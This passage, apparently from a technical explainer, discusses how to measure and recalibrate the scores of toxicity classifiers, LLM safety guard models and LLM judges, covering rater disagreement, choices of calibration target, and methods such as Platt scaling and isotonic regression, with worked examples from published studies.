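*Safety Reconstructed* (Lek, Mălan and colleagues, 2026), a newer comparison of 13 guards, tests the team's own LLaDA-Guard against models that include Llama Guard 4 and Qwen3Guard. LLaDA-Guard hides some of the words in a text and measures how well it can restore them, once assuming the text is safe and once assuming it is unsafe. It then converts the difference in log-probability into a score. This conversion assumes that safe and unsafe texts are equally common, so a site with few harmful texts would still need to adjust it.

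These are the averages over seven benchmarks for six of the guards:

| Guard model | ECE | Brier score | Log loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaDA-Guard 8B | 8.8% | 0.085 | 0.33 |
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 9.5% | 0.098 | 0.47 |
| WildGuard 7B | 10.9% | 0.104 | 0.48 |
| Granite Guardian 3.2 5B | 11.8% | 0.108 | 0.35 |
| Llama Guard 4 12B | 12.7% | 0.127 | 1.69 |
| Qwen3Guard 8B | 13.8% | 0.113 | 0.48 |

LLaDA-Guard was best on all three measures. The paper's abstract contrasts its ECE with Qwen3Guard's, but Llama Guard 3's was much closer to it. One measure isn't enough. Llama Guard 4's ECE is near Granite Guardian's, but its log loss is almost five times as high, and well above the 0.69 that a program would get by returning 0.5 for every text. This is probably because Llama Guard 4 gave a number of wrong verdicts with near-certainty.

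Lek and colleagues measured such mistakes with an *overconfident error rate*, the share of all texts that a guard misclassifies with a confidence above 90%. If we include a confidence of exactly 90%, the newspaper's rate is 31 in 1,000, from 16 violations that scored 0.1 and 15 harmless comments that scored 0.9. The researchers plotted their guards' rates without listing the values. LLaDA-Guard's rate was low, and Qwen3Guard's was substantially higher even though Qwen3Guard was the best at ranking unsafe texts above safe ones. A guard whose confidence never exceeds 90% would have a rate of zero, so the rate is informative only alongside a measure of how well the guard classifies. LLaDA-Guard also had the highest average F1, but it beat WildGuard by less than a tenth of a point.

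The developers ran this test themselves, on English texts with yes-or-no labels. One of the seven benchmarks, PHTest, contains only harmless prompts such as "how to kill a mosquito", so the ECE there mostly measures false alarms. Without PHTest, LLaDA-Guard still has the lowest ECE, at 7.7% compared with WildGuard's 8.8%. On OpenAI's dataset, however, LLaDA-Guard's ECE was 16.0%, more than twice Llama Guard 3's 7.1%.

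The two studies also report different ECEs for the same guards. Liu and colleagues found that WildGuard's ECE was 33.8% on OpenAI's dataset and 19.8% on ToxicChat, while Lek and colleagues found 20.6% and 8.0%. Differences in the instructions given to the guard, the bins or the version of the dataset could explain this. Whatever the reason, it isn't safe to compare ECEs from different papers.

Some of the error in scores for responses may come from guards judging the prompt instead of the response. Lek and colleagues paired each of 250 safe responses with a safe prompt and then with an unsafe one. Qwen3Guard flagged the responses 42 percentage points more often after the unsafe prompts, WildGuard 31 points and LLaDA-Guard 6. A guard that makes this error can look calibrated on a benchmark where harmful requests usually get harmful answers, but score far too high on a chatbot that refuses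 such requests.

### Agreement for scores that are not probabilities

We can compare a judge's rubric totals with the totals that people give using the same rubric, even though a rubric total isn't a probability. It helps to check whether the judge puts the texts in the same order as the people, whether it scores higher or lower on average, and how far apart the two can be on a single text.

*Spearman's rank correlation* measures how closely two sets of scores agree in order, and is 1 when the rankings are identical. The *mean offset* is the judge's score minus the human score, averaged over the texts. The *limits of agreement* are the mean offset plus and minus 1.96 standard deviations of the differences, a range that should contain about 95% of the differences. If a judge always gave exactly 20 points more than people did, its rank correlation would be 1, its mean offset and both limits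 would be 20, and subtracting 20 from its scores would make them match the human scores.

In *FUSE*, Jin, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested 12 commercial language models on dangerous chemistry and biology and had GPT-4o-mini score the results from 0 to 100 on two rubrics. The defence rubric measures how well a model resists an attacker over a five-round conversation, so a higher score means safer behaviour. The harm rubric measures how usable a dangerous answer is, so a higher score means more harmful content. Three experts in chemical and biological safety scored 50 conversations and 50 answers without seeing GPT-4o-mini's scores or the models' names.

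| | Defence | Harm |
|---|---|---|
| Rank correlation of judge and expert average | 0.78 | 0.63 |
| Mean offset (judge minus experts) | +23.8 | +18.4 |
| Limits of agreement | −28 to 75 | −14 to 50 |

The judge put the items in broadly the same order as the experts. But compared with the experts' scores, its scores on average made the models look safer on defence and their answers look more dangerous on harm. The limits are so wide that a single score is a poor guide to what the experts would think. If the judge gives a conversation 80 for defence, the experts' average could plausibly be anywhere from 5 to 100. If it gives an answer 60 for harm, their average could be anywhere from 10 to 74.

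The offset depends on how bad the text is, so subtracting its mean wouldn't solve the problem. The judge's defence score was typically 3.5 points above the experts' when most of them considered a conversation safe, but 46 points above for unsafe conversations, which matter most. For harm scores, the offset was larger on answers that the experts considered safe (31.7 points) than on unsafe ones (2.3 points). The offset also depends on the experts. One was stricter than the other two, and rescaling that expert's harm scores reduced the offset from 18.4 to 15.4 points.

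Jin and colleagues conclude that the judge can rank models but can't measure absolute risk. Rankings on the harm rubric also need care, because the average scores of the 12 models lie within 8.6 points of one another. GPT-4o-mini scored answers from other GPT models 7.9 points higher than five alternative judges did on average, but answers from other model families only 1.4 to 2.6 points higher. That difference could change the order of models from different companies.

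## What to calibrate against when raters disagree

People who label toxic text, such as the three experts who checked GPT-4o-mini's scores, can differ in how strict they are. So anyone calibrating a score has to decide whose judgments it should match.

For *Designing Toxic Content Classification for a Diversity of Perspectives*, 17,280 people in the United States each rated 20 comments from Twitter, Reddit and 4chan on a five-step scale. On 85% of the 107,620 comments, the five raters did not all choose the same step. This probably overstates the disagreement in ordinary traffic, because the researchers included more comments from the ranges of Perspective scores where pilot raters had agreed least, and because one "slightly toxic" rating alongside four "not at all toxic" ratings counts as disagreement. But even among comments with a median rating of "not at all toxic", all five raters agreed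 on only 28%.

One tweet mocked someone for making memes all day "like a little lunatic". Two raters called it very toxic, one moderately toxic, one slightly toxic and one not toxic at all. The tweet's observed rater share is 0.6 if ratings of "moderately toxic" or higher count as toxic, and 0.8 if "slightly toxic" also counts.

The researchers then estimated how a rater's traits changed the odds of calling a random comment at least moderately toxic, with the other traits held constant:

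| Rater | Compared with | Odds multiplied by |
|---|---|---|
| Religion is very important to them | Religion is not important | 1.84 |
| LGBTQ+ | Not LGBTQ+ | 1.64 |
| Has been a target of toxic content | Has not | 1.48 |
| Parent | Not a parent | 1.33 |
| Ethnic or racial minority | Not a minority | 1.13 |
| Has seen others targeted | Has not | 0.78 |

If 30% of otherwise similar raters call a comment toxic, multiplying the odds by 1.64 raises the share to 41%. Men and women did not differ significantly. Raters answered the questions about harassment after rating the comments, which may have influenced their answers.

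These traits leave much of the disagreement unexplained. The researchers applied a threshold to Perspective's score to predict which comments people would not want to see. Setting a separate threshold for each age group improved accuracy by 20.6%, more than for any other trait, while setting one for each person improved it by 86%. The 86% is probably too high, because the researchers don't describe testing on separate comments, and a threshold fitted to a person's 20 ratings tends to predict those ratings better than new ones.

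*Calibrate, Don't Retrain* (Bisharat, Skees and colleagues, 2026) reports even less agreement about severity. Of 9,553 Instagram comments that at least three of five crowd workers had called cyberbullying, only 4.1% got the same severity level (mild, moderate or severe) from all five. A second dataset, about irony, shows that two groups can flag similar shares of texts but disagree about which ones. Men called 32.3% of the texts ironic and women 30.4%, but their majority verdicts differed on 26% of the texts. Small panels would produce some of those differences by chance.

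### Why an exact score can look miscalibrated

*Stop Measuring Calibration When Humans Disagree* (Baan, Aziz and colleagues, 2022) argues that the majority label is the wrong thing to calibrate against when people disagree. Suppose 60% of raters object to each of 100 comments. A model that scores every comment 0.6 gives the exact probability that a randomly drawn rater objects. But the majority label is positive for all 100, so the score is 0.4 too low when measured against that label. A model that scored them all 1 would match the majority label but overstate the probability that a random rater objects by 0.4.

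The same thing happens with any mixture of comments. A model that predicts every rater share exactly always matches the majority's answer, so its accuracy is 1. Its average confidence is below 1 whenever any rater disagrees, and the difference counts as calibration error.

This error also depends on how many raters label each comment. If five people vote on each of the 100 comments, about 68 will get a positive majority label, and the score of 0.6 is off by about 0.08. With hundreds of raters per comment, the error is close to 0.4, although the model and the pool of raters haven't changed.

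Baan and colleagues conclude that majority accuracy is a bad standard for calibration. They are right if the goal is to predict how people will react to a text. But it is still meaningful to say that a majority of five raters would label 80% of such comments positive, and a site that decides by such votes may need that number. A low error against the majority label is not evidence that the scores reflect how divided people are.

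Their alternative compares the model with the raters one text at a time, using three measures:

- The *entropy error* is the entropy of the model's probabilities minus the entropy of the raters' answers. Entropy measures how evenly the answers are spread, and for two answers it is highest at 50/50.
- The *ranking score* is the share of texts for which the model puts the possible answers in the same order of popularity as the raters do.
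- The *distribution error* is half the sum of the absolute differences between the model's probabilities and the raters' shares. With only two possible answers, it is simply the distance between the score and the rater share.

For a comment with a rater share of 0.6, three possible scores compare as follows:

| Score | Entropy error, in bits | Same order as the raters? | Distribution error |
|---|---|---|---|
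| 0.6 | 0 | Yes | 0 |
| 0.4 | 0 | No | 0.2 |
| 0.9 | −0.50 | Yes | 0.3 |

A score of 0.4 has the right amount of uncertainty but implies the wrong answer, while 0.9 implies the right answer with far too much confidence. Only the distribution error detects both problems.

Baan and colleagues tried these measures on ChaosNLI, a dataset in which 100 people judged whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it, or does neither. They compared the language model RoBERTa with an "oracle" that returns the actual share of raters who chose each answer. The oracle had an ECE of 0.25 and RoBERTa had 0.14, so the usual measure ranked the perfect model below RoBERTa. Temperature scaling cut RoBERTa's ECE to 0.03, but its average distribution error fell only from 0.26 to 0.22. After scaling, RoBERTa made fewer very bad errors but also matched the raters closely on fewer texts.

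ChaosNLI was built from sentence pairs on which earlier raters had disagreed. The oracle's ECE would be much smaller on a site where nearly everyone agrees that most comments are harmless. The problem would remain for the disputed comments, where a moderator most needs a reliable score.

### Four possible targets

| Target | What a score of 0.8 would claim | Where it fits |
|---|---|---|
| Rater share | On average, 8 in 10 people in the pool object to such texts | Predicting how an audience will react |
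| Majority label | 8 in 10 such texts get a positive vote from a panel of a stated size | Reproducing a benchmark, or a panel that decides by vote |
| Policy label | 8 in 10 such texts break the written rules | Removals, suspensions and appeals |
| Share within a named group | On average, 8 in 10 members of that group object to such texts | Protecting the people a text targets, or filters that users choose |

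The choice of target can greatly change the correct score. Suppose 10% of a newspaper's readers are gay, and someone posts a joke about gay people. If 90% of the gay readers and 30% of the others object, the rater share is (0.1 × 0.9) + (0.9 × 0.3) = 0.36, so the majority label is negative. The share among gay readers is 0.9. If the newspaper's rules forbid jokes that demean a group, the policy label may be positive whatever the readers think.

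A score for a named group requires judgments from that group. Bisharat and colleagues compared ways of predicting men's and women's judgments of irony with one shared model. Training the model on the full spread of labels fit both groups slightly better than a calibrated model trained on majority labels. But the fit was still worse for women than for men, by almost the same amount, because the model gives one answer per text even when the two groups would judge it differently. Giving each group its own answer requires knowing which rater gave which label, which their Instagram data doesn't record.

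#### When disagreement is a mistake

A platform that enforces written rules has good reasons to use the policy label. Users can read the rules before they post, two people who post the same remark should get the same ruling, and a hostile majority shouldn't be able to get a permitted opinion removed just by objecting to it. If a reviewer approves a post containing a neo-Nazi code because she doesn't recognise it, she has made a mistake, and counting her verdict as one opinion in five would build that mistake into the score.

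Researchers call this way of labelling *prescriptive* because raters apply a rule, and call it *descriptive* when raters give their own opinions. Raters who apply a rule can still disagree. Bisharat and colleagues showed raters the surrounding comments and gave them a definition and an example for each severity level, but the raters agreed completely on only one comment in 25. Bisharat and colleagues attribute the remaining disagreement to the subjectivity of the task, not to unclear instructions.

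That conclusion seems too strong. The definitions separate "mildly offensive" from "intense, offensive" language, and two people can draw that line in different places without disagreeing about what is harmful. When two raters disagreed about severity, they were only one level apart 68.7% of the time. The larger differences are harder to explain. When most raters called a comment severe, 27% of the dissenting labels were "mild". Some raters may have sincerely thought these comments harmless, or they may have been careless, but the researchers couldn't tell which without knowing the raters' identities.

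*A Framework for Evaluating LLMs Under Task Indeterminacy* distinguishes two reasons a question may have no single right answer. An *ambiguous* question leaves out context, such as what the speaker meant, and a *vague* one relies on a poorly defined concept. A platform can often reduce ambiguity by showing reviewers the rest of the conversation, and vagueness by rewriting the rule. It can then ask the reviewers who disagreed to judge again without seeing their colleagues' votes. If trained reviewers still split three to two, the platform has to name someone whose ruling is final or calibrate to the share of reviewers who find a violation.

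### When both answers are reasonable

A yes-or-no question creates a further problem, because some raters may think that either answer would be reasonable. Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2025), in *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels*, model three reasons why verdicts differ: raters interpret the text differently, they make mistakes, or they have to pick one of several answers they would accept. If nobody makes mistakes, the share who pick "toxic" is

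P(picks toxic) = P(accepts only toxic) + P(accepts both) × P(picks toxic | accepts both)

Suppose 30% of raters accept only "toxic", 30% accept only "not toxic" and 40% accept both. If each rater must pick one label, the share of "toxic" labels will be 0.3 if those who accept both always pick "not toxic", 0.7 if they always pick "toxic", and 0.5 if they pick each half the time. In every case, 70% of raters consider "toxic" a reasonable answer. Guerdan and colleagues prove that we can't determine which answers raters would accept from the single answers they give, unless the question has a separate option for each possible view, such as "both are reasonable".

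This affects which judge model a developer should choose, since models and people may resolve the same doubt in opposite directions. Guerdan and colleagues tested five language models as judges on Civil Comments, a public dataset of online comments. The raters' answers didn't show how many of those who picked "not toxic" or "hard to say" would also have accepted "toxic", so the researchers tried a range of values for that share, β. They counted a comment as toxic if at least half the raters would accept that label, then measured how often each judge made the same decision. These are the results for two of the judges:

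| Assumed β | Claude Sonnet 3.5 | Mistral Small |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.61 | 0.06 |
| 0.1 | 0.66 | 0.26 |
| 0.2 | 0.68 | 0.52 |
| 0.3 | 0.55 | 0.84 |
| 0.4 | 0.42 | 1.00 |

The usual method picks the judge that most often matches the majority's answer. It chooses Claude Sonnet 3.5 for every β, but at β = 0.3 that judge performs 34% worse than Mistral Small, because β changes which comments count as toxic. If a share p of raters picked "toxic" and a share β of the rest would also accept it, the total share who would accept it is p + β(1 − p). At β = 0.3, half the raters would accept "toxic" when only 29% picked it.

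The 34% therefore depends on the value of β, which nobody measured in people. Guerdan and colleagues consider 0.3 plausible because the two judges that best matched the human ratings had values of 0.32 and 0.44, but the other three had values between 0.04 and 0.11. If β is 0.2 or less, the usual method picks the better of the two judges. *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy*, the published version of the work, covers 11 rating tasks and nine commercial models and reports losses of up to 31%.

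Even a small β can greatly change reported rates. In Guerdan and colleagues' data, raising β from 0 to 0.05 doubled the estimated share of toxic comments. A developer still designing the labelling task can avoid guessing β by adding the missing option. In simulations, one rating per text with a complete set of options was as useful for choosing a judge as three with an incomplete set.

### Matching the raters without retraining

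Rater share may still be a usable target for classifiers that learned from majority labels, as most existing ones did. Bisharat and colleagues tested how much of the raters' disagreement such a model can reproduce after a correction to its output. Their model read an Instagram comment with the five comments before it, and returned probabilities for mild, moderate and severe. For each comment, they took the difference between each probability and the share of raters who chose that level, squared the three differences and added them up. They call the average over all comments a Brier score. It isn't comparable with the newspaper's Brier score, which used yes-or-no outcomes.

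| Step | Error | Part of the possible improvement |
|---|---|---|
| Model trained on majority labels | 0.294 | 0% |
| Temperature scaling, fitted to majority labels | 0.182 | 50% |
| 12-number correction, fitted to majority labels | 0.164 | 58% |
| 12-number correction, fitted to the spread of labels | 0.144 | 67% |
| The same correction, after retraining on the spread of labels | 0.137 | 70% |
| Lowest achievable error with so few raters | 0.069 | 100% |

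Half the possible improvement came from making an overconfident model less confident, which required no information about disagreement. Fitting the correction to the spread of labels helped further, and retraining added little. Even a model that predicted the whole pool's views exactly would have an error of about 0.069, because each comment's raters are only a small sample of the pool. A model given only the text may not achieve an error that low.

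The result held only partly on two other datasets. For irony, temperature scaling achieved 63% of the possible improvement, and the 12-number correction added nothing. For abuse directed at chatbots, temperature scaling achieved 27%, the larger correction 22%, and retraining 32%. The 27% figure contradicts Bisharat and colleagues' claim that temperature scaling recovers most of the gap on all three datasets. Their advice to calibrate first is still sensible, since it takes so little effort.

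The correction also needs only one label per comment. Its error was 0.146 whether the researchers fitted it to all the labels or to a single label per comment, because its 12 numbers are estimated from thousands of comments together. A site with one verdict per comment can therefore calibrate to rater share, provided that different people supplied those verdicts.

Corrected scores describe the rater pool well on average, but they don't show which comments raters will disagree about. The model's uncertainty barely distinguished disputed comments from undisputed ones (an AUC of 0.54, where 0.5 is chance), and calibration didn't help. The errors were also largest on comments where all five raters agreed, because a model that has learned to predict disagreement rarely gives any answer a probability near 1.

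#### Using disagreement to decide when to abstain

*Crowd-Calibrator* (Khurana, Nalisnick and colleagues, 2024) uses disagreement to decide when to withhold a classifier's answer, not to correct its score. The method estimates how a crowd would label a text, measures how far the classifier's probabilities are from that estimate, and withholds the answer if the distance is too large. The best versions also withhold answers when the classifier's confidence is low.

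The crowd's view of a new text is hard to estimate. For hate speech, Khurana and colleagues trained a small model to imitate each of 24 raters who had each labelled more than 2,000 texts, then combined the models' predictions. They compared this approach with the simple rule of answering only when the classifier's confidence is high. Accuracy, averaged over all possible shares of texts answered, was almost the same for the two approaches, at 0.929 and 0.930.

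The method did better on three hate-speech datasets that the classifier hadn't seen in training. On one of them, HateCheck, it scored 0.726, compared with 0.570 for the simple rule. But these results are for the group of imitated raters that worked best on each dataset, so a user who has to choose the group in advance may do worse.

On ChaosNLI, where they could learn from 100 labels per text, the figure rose from 0.811 to 0.858. With a required accuracy of 90%, the classifier could answer 36% of the texts instead of 8%. This test used only 312 sentence pairs, and few moderation datasets have close to 100 labels per text.

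Bisharat and colleagues' results give little reason to expect a similar gain in content moderation. When they sent the 30% of comments with the least confident predictions to human reviewers, the model was right on 77.0% of the rest. Sending the comments on which raters actually disagreed most instead gave 75.0%, and combining the two rankings gave 77.2%.

### How many raters each text needs

If a fraction q of the pool would object to a comment, and n people drawn at random give their verdicts, the observed share has a standard error of

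√(q(1 − q) / n)

For a true share of 0.6, this gives:

| Raters per text | Standard error |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.49 |
| 3 | 0.28 |
| 5 | 0.22 |
| 10 | 0.15 |
| 25 | 0.10 |
| 100 | 0.05 |

When 60% of the rater pool would call a comment toxic, a single rater disagrees with the majority 40% of the time. With five raters, about one in six such comments will be called toxic by at most one rater or by all five. In simulations by Guerdan and colleagues, which used a wide range of rater shares, decisions based on one rating differed from decisions based on the whole pool for 30% of texts.

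*Designing Toxic Content Classification for a Diversity of Perspectives* used five raters per comment, a number chosen after a pilot in which ten people rated each of 200 comments. The average of two ratings was within 10% of the ten-person average for 37% of the comments, and the average of five ratings was that close for 78%. This comparison overstates how accurate five raters are, because their own ratings make up half of the ten-person average. That average is also only a rough estimate of the whole pool's view.

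The best number of raters per text depends on whether the score has to be right for one text or for a group. Suppose a site can pay for 5,000 verdicts on comments that all scored about 0.6. The average rater share is 0.6, and the shares of individual comments vary around it with a standard deviation of 0.2. Collecting five verdicts on each of 1,000 comments estimates the average with a standard error of 0.009, compared with 0.007 for one verdict on each of 5,000 comments. With a fixed number of verdicts, it is therefore better to check calibration to rater share with more texts than with more raters per text.

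One verdict per text can't show whether the individual comments are close to 0.6 or far from it, but two can. If y₁ and y₂ are the verdicts of two independent raters, recorded as 1 or 0, the average of

(s − y₁)(s − y₂)

estimates the mean squared distance between the score s and the true rater share. Take a comment with a score and a rater share of 0.6. Both raters object 36% of the time, which gives a product of 0.16. Neither objects 16% of the time, which gives 0.36, and they split 48% of the time, which gives −0.24. The average is exactly 0, as it should be. If the rater share were 0.9, the average would be 0.09, or 0.3². The chance element in the two verdicts cancels out, so this measure doesn't have the minimum error that Bisharat and colleagues had to allow for.

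Baan and colleagues' distribution error needs larger panels of raters. They describe it as a proper scoring rule, meaning that the true probabilities get the best result on average, but with few raters a wrong score can do better. If one person in ten objects to a comment, a panel of five will usually contain nobody who does. Across such panels, the share of raters who object is on average 0.100 away from a score of 0, but 0.118 away from the correct score of 0.1. With 100 raters per text, as in ChaosNLI, this problem hardly matters.

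All of these calculations assume that raters are independent draws from the right pool. In *Designing Toxic Content Classification for a Diversity of Perspectives*, the same five people rated the same 20 comments, so one unusually strict rater raised the observed toxicity of all 20. To learn what a small group thinks of a comment, a site has to recruit raters from that group, because a random panel will often include none of its members. If 10% of a newspaper's readers are gay, a random panel of five readers will include no gay readers 59% of the time.

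## How to recalibrate a score

Once a site has chosen its target and found its raters, it can correct a classifier's scores without retraining the classifier. *Recalibration* means fitting a function, here called a map, from each raw score to the frequency of the event among texts with that score. The newspaper could do it like this:

1. Score every comment in the population it cares about.
2. Draw comments from the whole range of scores.
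3. Have raters label them without seeing the scores.
4. Fit the map on most of the labelled comments.
5. Test the map on the rest.
6. Report how uncertain the map is at each score.

### Sampling by score

Oversampling high scores helps here, as it does when measuring calibration. A random sample of 300 comments would include only about 15 above 0.7. Labeling 100 comments from each of the three score ranges instead cuts the margin of error for the top range from 23 percentage points to 9.

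Sampling by score doesn't change the map, provided the draw is random within each range. The map describes the share of violations among comments with a given score, which doesn't depend on how many of those comments the newspaper draws. However, about 31% of the 300 comments would be violations, compared with 8% of all comments, so the newspaper would have to weight each range by its real size before reporting an overall rate. In *Calibrate-Extrapolate*, Wu and Resnick (2024) tested this kind of sampling on 20,000 simulated texts, 20% of them positive. Adding up the raw scores gave an estimate of 39.7% positive. Fitting a map to at most 200 texts from each tenth of the scale and adding up the corrected scores gave 20.4%.

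### Temperature scaling and Platt scaling

Both of these methods change the logit z, the raw number that a classifier squeezes into the range from 0 to 1. Liu and colleagues say that the corrections they tried don't apply to closed models, which don't reveal their logits. For a single yes-or-no probability, however, anyone can recover the logit from the score:

z = ln(s / (1 − s))

A score of exactly 0 or 1 has no finite logit, so software first moves it slightly inwards.

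*Temperature scaling* divides every logit by one positive number T, chosen to minimise the log loss on the labelled texts:

s′ = 1 / (1 + e^(−z/T))

A logit of 1.5 gives a score of 0.82. Dividing the logit by a temperature of 2 lowers the score to 0.68, and a temperature of 10 lowers it to 0.54. No temperature can move a score from one side of 0.5 to the other, because dividing a logit by a positive number doesn't change its sign. Temperature scaling can therefore correct a classifier whose scores are too close to 0 and 1, or too close to 0.5, but not one whose scores are too high overall.

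*Platt scaling* adds an intercept:

s′ = 1 / (1 + e^(−(az + b)))

The slope a multiplies every logit, as 1/T does, and the intercept b shifts every logit by the same amount. With a = 0.5 and b = −1.5, the logit of 1.5 becomes −0.75 and the score drops from 0.82 to 0.32. If a is 1, the intercept multiplies the odds of every score by e^b, so an intercept of −ln k corrects for training data in which the developer kept only one in k harmless comments.

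The newspaper's 1,000 labelled comments show how much the intercept can matter. For simplicity, suppose again that every comment has the mean score of its bin:

| Raw score | Observed violations | After temperature scaling | After Platt scaling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 2% | 0.04 | 0.02 |
| 0.5 | 20% | 0.50 | 0.19 |
| 0.9 | 70% | 0.96 | 0.72 |

Taken together, the top and bottom bins make the classifier look underconfident, so the best temperature is 0.67, which moves high scores towards 1 and low scores towards 0. This lowers the log loss from 0.262 to 0.237 but makes the top scores worse. No temperature can change a score of 0.5, because its logit is 0. Platt scaling, with a = 1.085 and b = −1.46, brings the scores within two percentage points of the observed frequency in every bin.

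*On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Guo, Pleiss and colleagues, 2017) did much to popularize temperature scaling, testing it on 19 combinations of networks and datasets. For one image classifier with 100 categories, temperature scaling cut the ECE from 16.5% to 1.3%, while isotonic regression reduced it only to 5.0%. Most of the tests involved many categories. On the one yes-or-no task, judging whether film reviews were positive, isotonic regression did slightly better than temperature scaling (1.7% against 1.8%). The tests also assumed that the fitting and test data came from the same distribution. That assumption doesn't hold when a toxicity score is fitted to a half-toxic training set and then used on text with a different proportion of toxic content.

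### Isotonic regression and splines

Platt scaling assumes that the map has a particular S-shape. *Isotonic regression* assumes only that it never falls as the score rises. It looks for the function f that minimises

Σ (f(sᵢ) − yᵢ)², with f(s) ≤ f(s′) whenever s < s′

where yᵢ is 1 for a violation and 0 otherwise. The procedure amounts to merging neighbours that are in the wrong order. Suppose the newspaper labels 50 comments at each of the scores 0.6, 0.7, 0.8 and 0.9 and finds 5, 15, 10 and 30 violations. The frequencies are 0.1, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.6, which fall between 0.7 and 0.8. Isotonic regression pools those two groups, which have 25 violations in 100 comments, and returns 0.1, 0.25, 0.25 and 0.6.

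Isotonic regression can correct scores whenever the probability of a violation rises with the score, whatever the shape of the curve, but it needs more labels than Platt scaling. It is least reliable at the ends of the scale. If the three highest-scoring comments in the sample all happen to be violations, it will assign a probability of 1 to every future comment that scores as high.

A *spline* is a smooth curve made of several short pieces, so it can bend where the data require it without the jumps of isotonic regression. In a Bayesian version, the software gives each possible curve a weight:

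weight(f) = prior(f) × Π f(sᵢ) × Π (1 − f(sⱼ))

The first product runs over the toxic texts and the second over the others. A curve gets more weight if it makes the actual labels more likely, and the prior represents how plausible each curve was before anyone saw the labels. The software then draws many curves in proportion to their weights. The spread of these curves at a given score shows how uncertain the probability still is given the labels, and more labels would help where the spread is wide.

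### Correcting for the output on an empty message

The methods so far all require labels. *Contextual calibration* doesn't. Its user gives the guard a message with no content, such as a single space, and treats whatever the guard returns as its bias. The correction divides the probability of each verdict by its probability for the empty message, then rescales the two results so that they add up to 1. In terms of logits, this is

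z′ = z − z(empty)

which is Platt scaling with a slope of 1 and an intercept that comes from one test message instead of labelled data.

Liu and colleagues report that WildGuard gave a message consisting of a single space a 99.5% probability of being safe. Its logit for "unsafe" was therefore −5.3, and the correction adds 5.3 to the logit of every other message. A score of 0.05 becomes 0.91. This explains how the method could make WildGuard almost perfect on sets of harmful prompts and much worse on OpenAI's mostly safe prompts. The defensive version of Aegis-Guard had the opposite bias, giving the space a 71% probability of being unsafe, so the correction lowers its scores.

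A message containing only a space is harmless, and WildGuard correctly scored it as harmless. After the correction, every guard gives it exactly 0.5, because the method wrongly assumes that an unbiased guard would rate an empty message as equally likely to be harmful or harmless. The method made more sense for its original purpose, stopping general language models from favouring one answer because of the wording of the instructions. For a safety score, I would use it only where labels are impossible to get, and even then it is hard to know whether it has helped.

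### Testing the map and showing its uncertainty

A flexible map can memorise the labels it was fitted to. *Calibrate, Don't Curate* (2026) combined the verdicts of several language-model judges into one score and compared ways of correcting it. On one benchmark, isotonic regression appeared to have a log loss of 0.001, compared with 0.022 for Platt scaling, but the scores took so few distinct values that the isotonic map had memorised the labels. The paper recommends Platt scaling as the safest default.

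The usual protection is to hold back a fifth of the labels for testing. When there are few labels, *cross-validation* makes better use of them. The newspaper would split its labelled comments into five parts, fit the map on four and test it on the fifth, then repeat this until each part has been used for testing. *Evaluating Multimodal LLMs for Inpatient Diagnosis* (2026) did this with 330 scores from expert panels to correct three language-model judges of medical diagnoses, then fitted the final maps on all 330. The judges' corrected scores matched the experts' on average, but isotonic regression guarantees this on the data used for fitting, so only the held-out results can show whether the correction works.

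To get error bars for Platt or isotonic maps, the newspaper can use a *bootstrap*. It draws a new sample of the same size from its labelled comments, with replacement, refits the map, and repeats this 1,000 times. The middle 95% of the refitted values at each score form the interval. If the newspaper originally sampled comments separately from each score range, it should also resample within each range. The result might show, for example, that a score of 0.9 corresponds to a probability between 0.6 and 0.8.

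### The election tweets

Vidgen and colleagues carried out the whole procedure in 2020, and their study is still the best example to follow. They collected 8.93 million tweets that mentioned or replied to candidates in roughly the three weeks before the 2017 British election, and scored them all with Perspective. They divided the scale into 20 steps of 0.05 and drew 50 tweets from each, 1,000 in all. Five annotators labelled every tweet in random order without seeing the scores. The annotators had at least six weeks' experience of labelling hateful content and two more weeks of training, but the only definition of toxicity they were given was Perspective's, which is one sentence long.

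The five annotators disagreed a good deal. One labelled 12 tweets toxic and another labelled 103. Vidgen and colleagues used the majority vote as the label, but they also fitted a separate curve for each annotator. All five curves lay well below Perspective's scores, so one or two lenient annotators can't explain the gap.

The majority's curve, a Bayesian spline, gave a probability of toxicity of only about 0.2 for a raw score near 0.7. Temperature scaling could not have made that correction, because it never moves a score across 0.5, but Platt scaling could with a slope of 1 and an intercept of −2.2. Isotonic regression gave a similar map that stayed inside the spline's error bars. The bars were narrow at low scores, where the annotators had found almost nothing toxic, and widest between about 0.5 and 0.8, where extra labels would have been most useful. The widest interval on the curve shrank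 as the number of labels grew, but more slowly as that number approached 1,000.

The results were worse for a second sample of 1,000 tweets, used to recalibrate a hate-speech classifier by Davidson and colleagues. The corrected probability never rose above 0.4, however high the raw score. Recalibration revealed that none of the classifier's scores reliably indicated hate in these tweets.

Vidgen and colleagues tested Perspective's map by fitting it on 80% of the labelled tweets and applying it to the other 20%. The Brier score fell from 0.25 to 0.06, but much of that improvement probably came from lowering the scores overall. If 10% of the held-out tweets were toxic by majority vote, a program that returned 0.10 for every tweet would have had a Brier score of 0.09.

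Both figures also describe the evenly sampled tweets, not ordinary traffic, where low scores are far more common. In the newspaper's random sample, the raw Brier score was 0.071 and the corrected one 0.050. With equal numbers drawn from the newspaper's three bins, the same classifier and map would have given 0.175 and 0.130. To describe ordinary traffic, Vidgen and colleagues would have had to weight each of the 20 steps by its share of the 8.93 million tweets.

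#### When the abuse happened

The correction also affected the conclusions about individual politicians. Ivan Lewis received about 3,700 tweets, of which ten scored above 0.7 but only two above 0.8, so the choice of threshold changed the measured amount of abuse fivefold. It also changed the dates on which he seemed to have been abused. With so few tweets above any threshold, one tweet more or less can create or remove an "event" on the timeline.

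Vidgen and colleagues suggest adding up probabilities instead of counting tweets above a threshold. Fifty tweets with a probability of 0.2 each then count as about ten toxic tweets, even if none would pass a threshold. This works only with corrected scores, because the raw scores of thousands of harmless tweets add up to what looks like a steady stream of abuse. For Diane Abbott, who received about 126,000 tweets, the corrected timeline looked much like a count of tweets scoring above 0.8, the threshold Perspective recommended.

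Nobody labelled all of Lewis's tweets, so the corrected timeline has no independent confirmation. It also relies on a curve fitted to tweets about candidates in general. If one candidate's abusers used coded language that Perspective scored low, the curve would understate the abuse that candidate received.

Vidgen and colleagues published their labels, annotation guidelines and code, so others can repeat the procedure. But their curve is out of date because Jigsaw has since retrained Perspective. Perspective is also about to close, so researchers are now more likely to need such a curve for a guard model or a prompted judge.

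### Prompted judges and small numbers of labels

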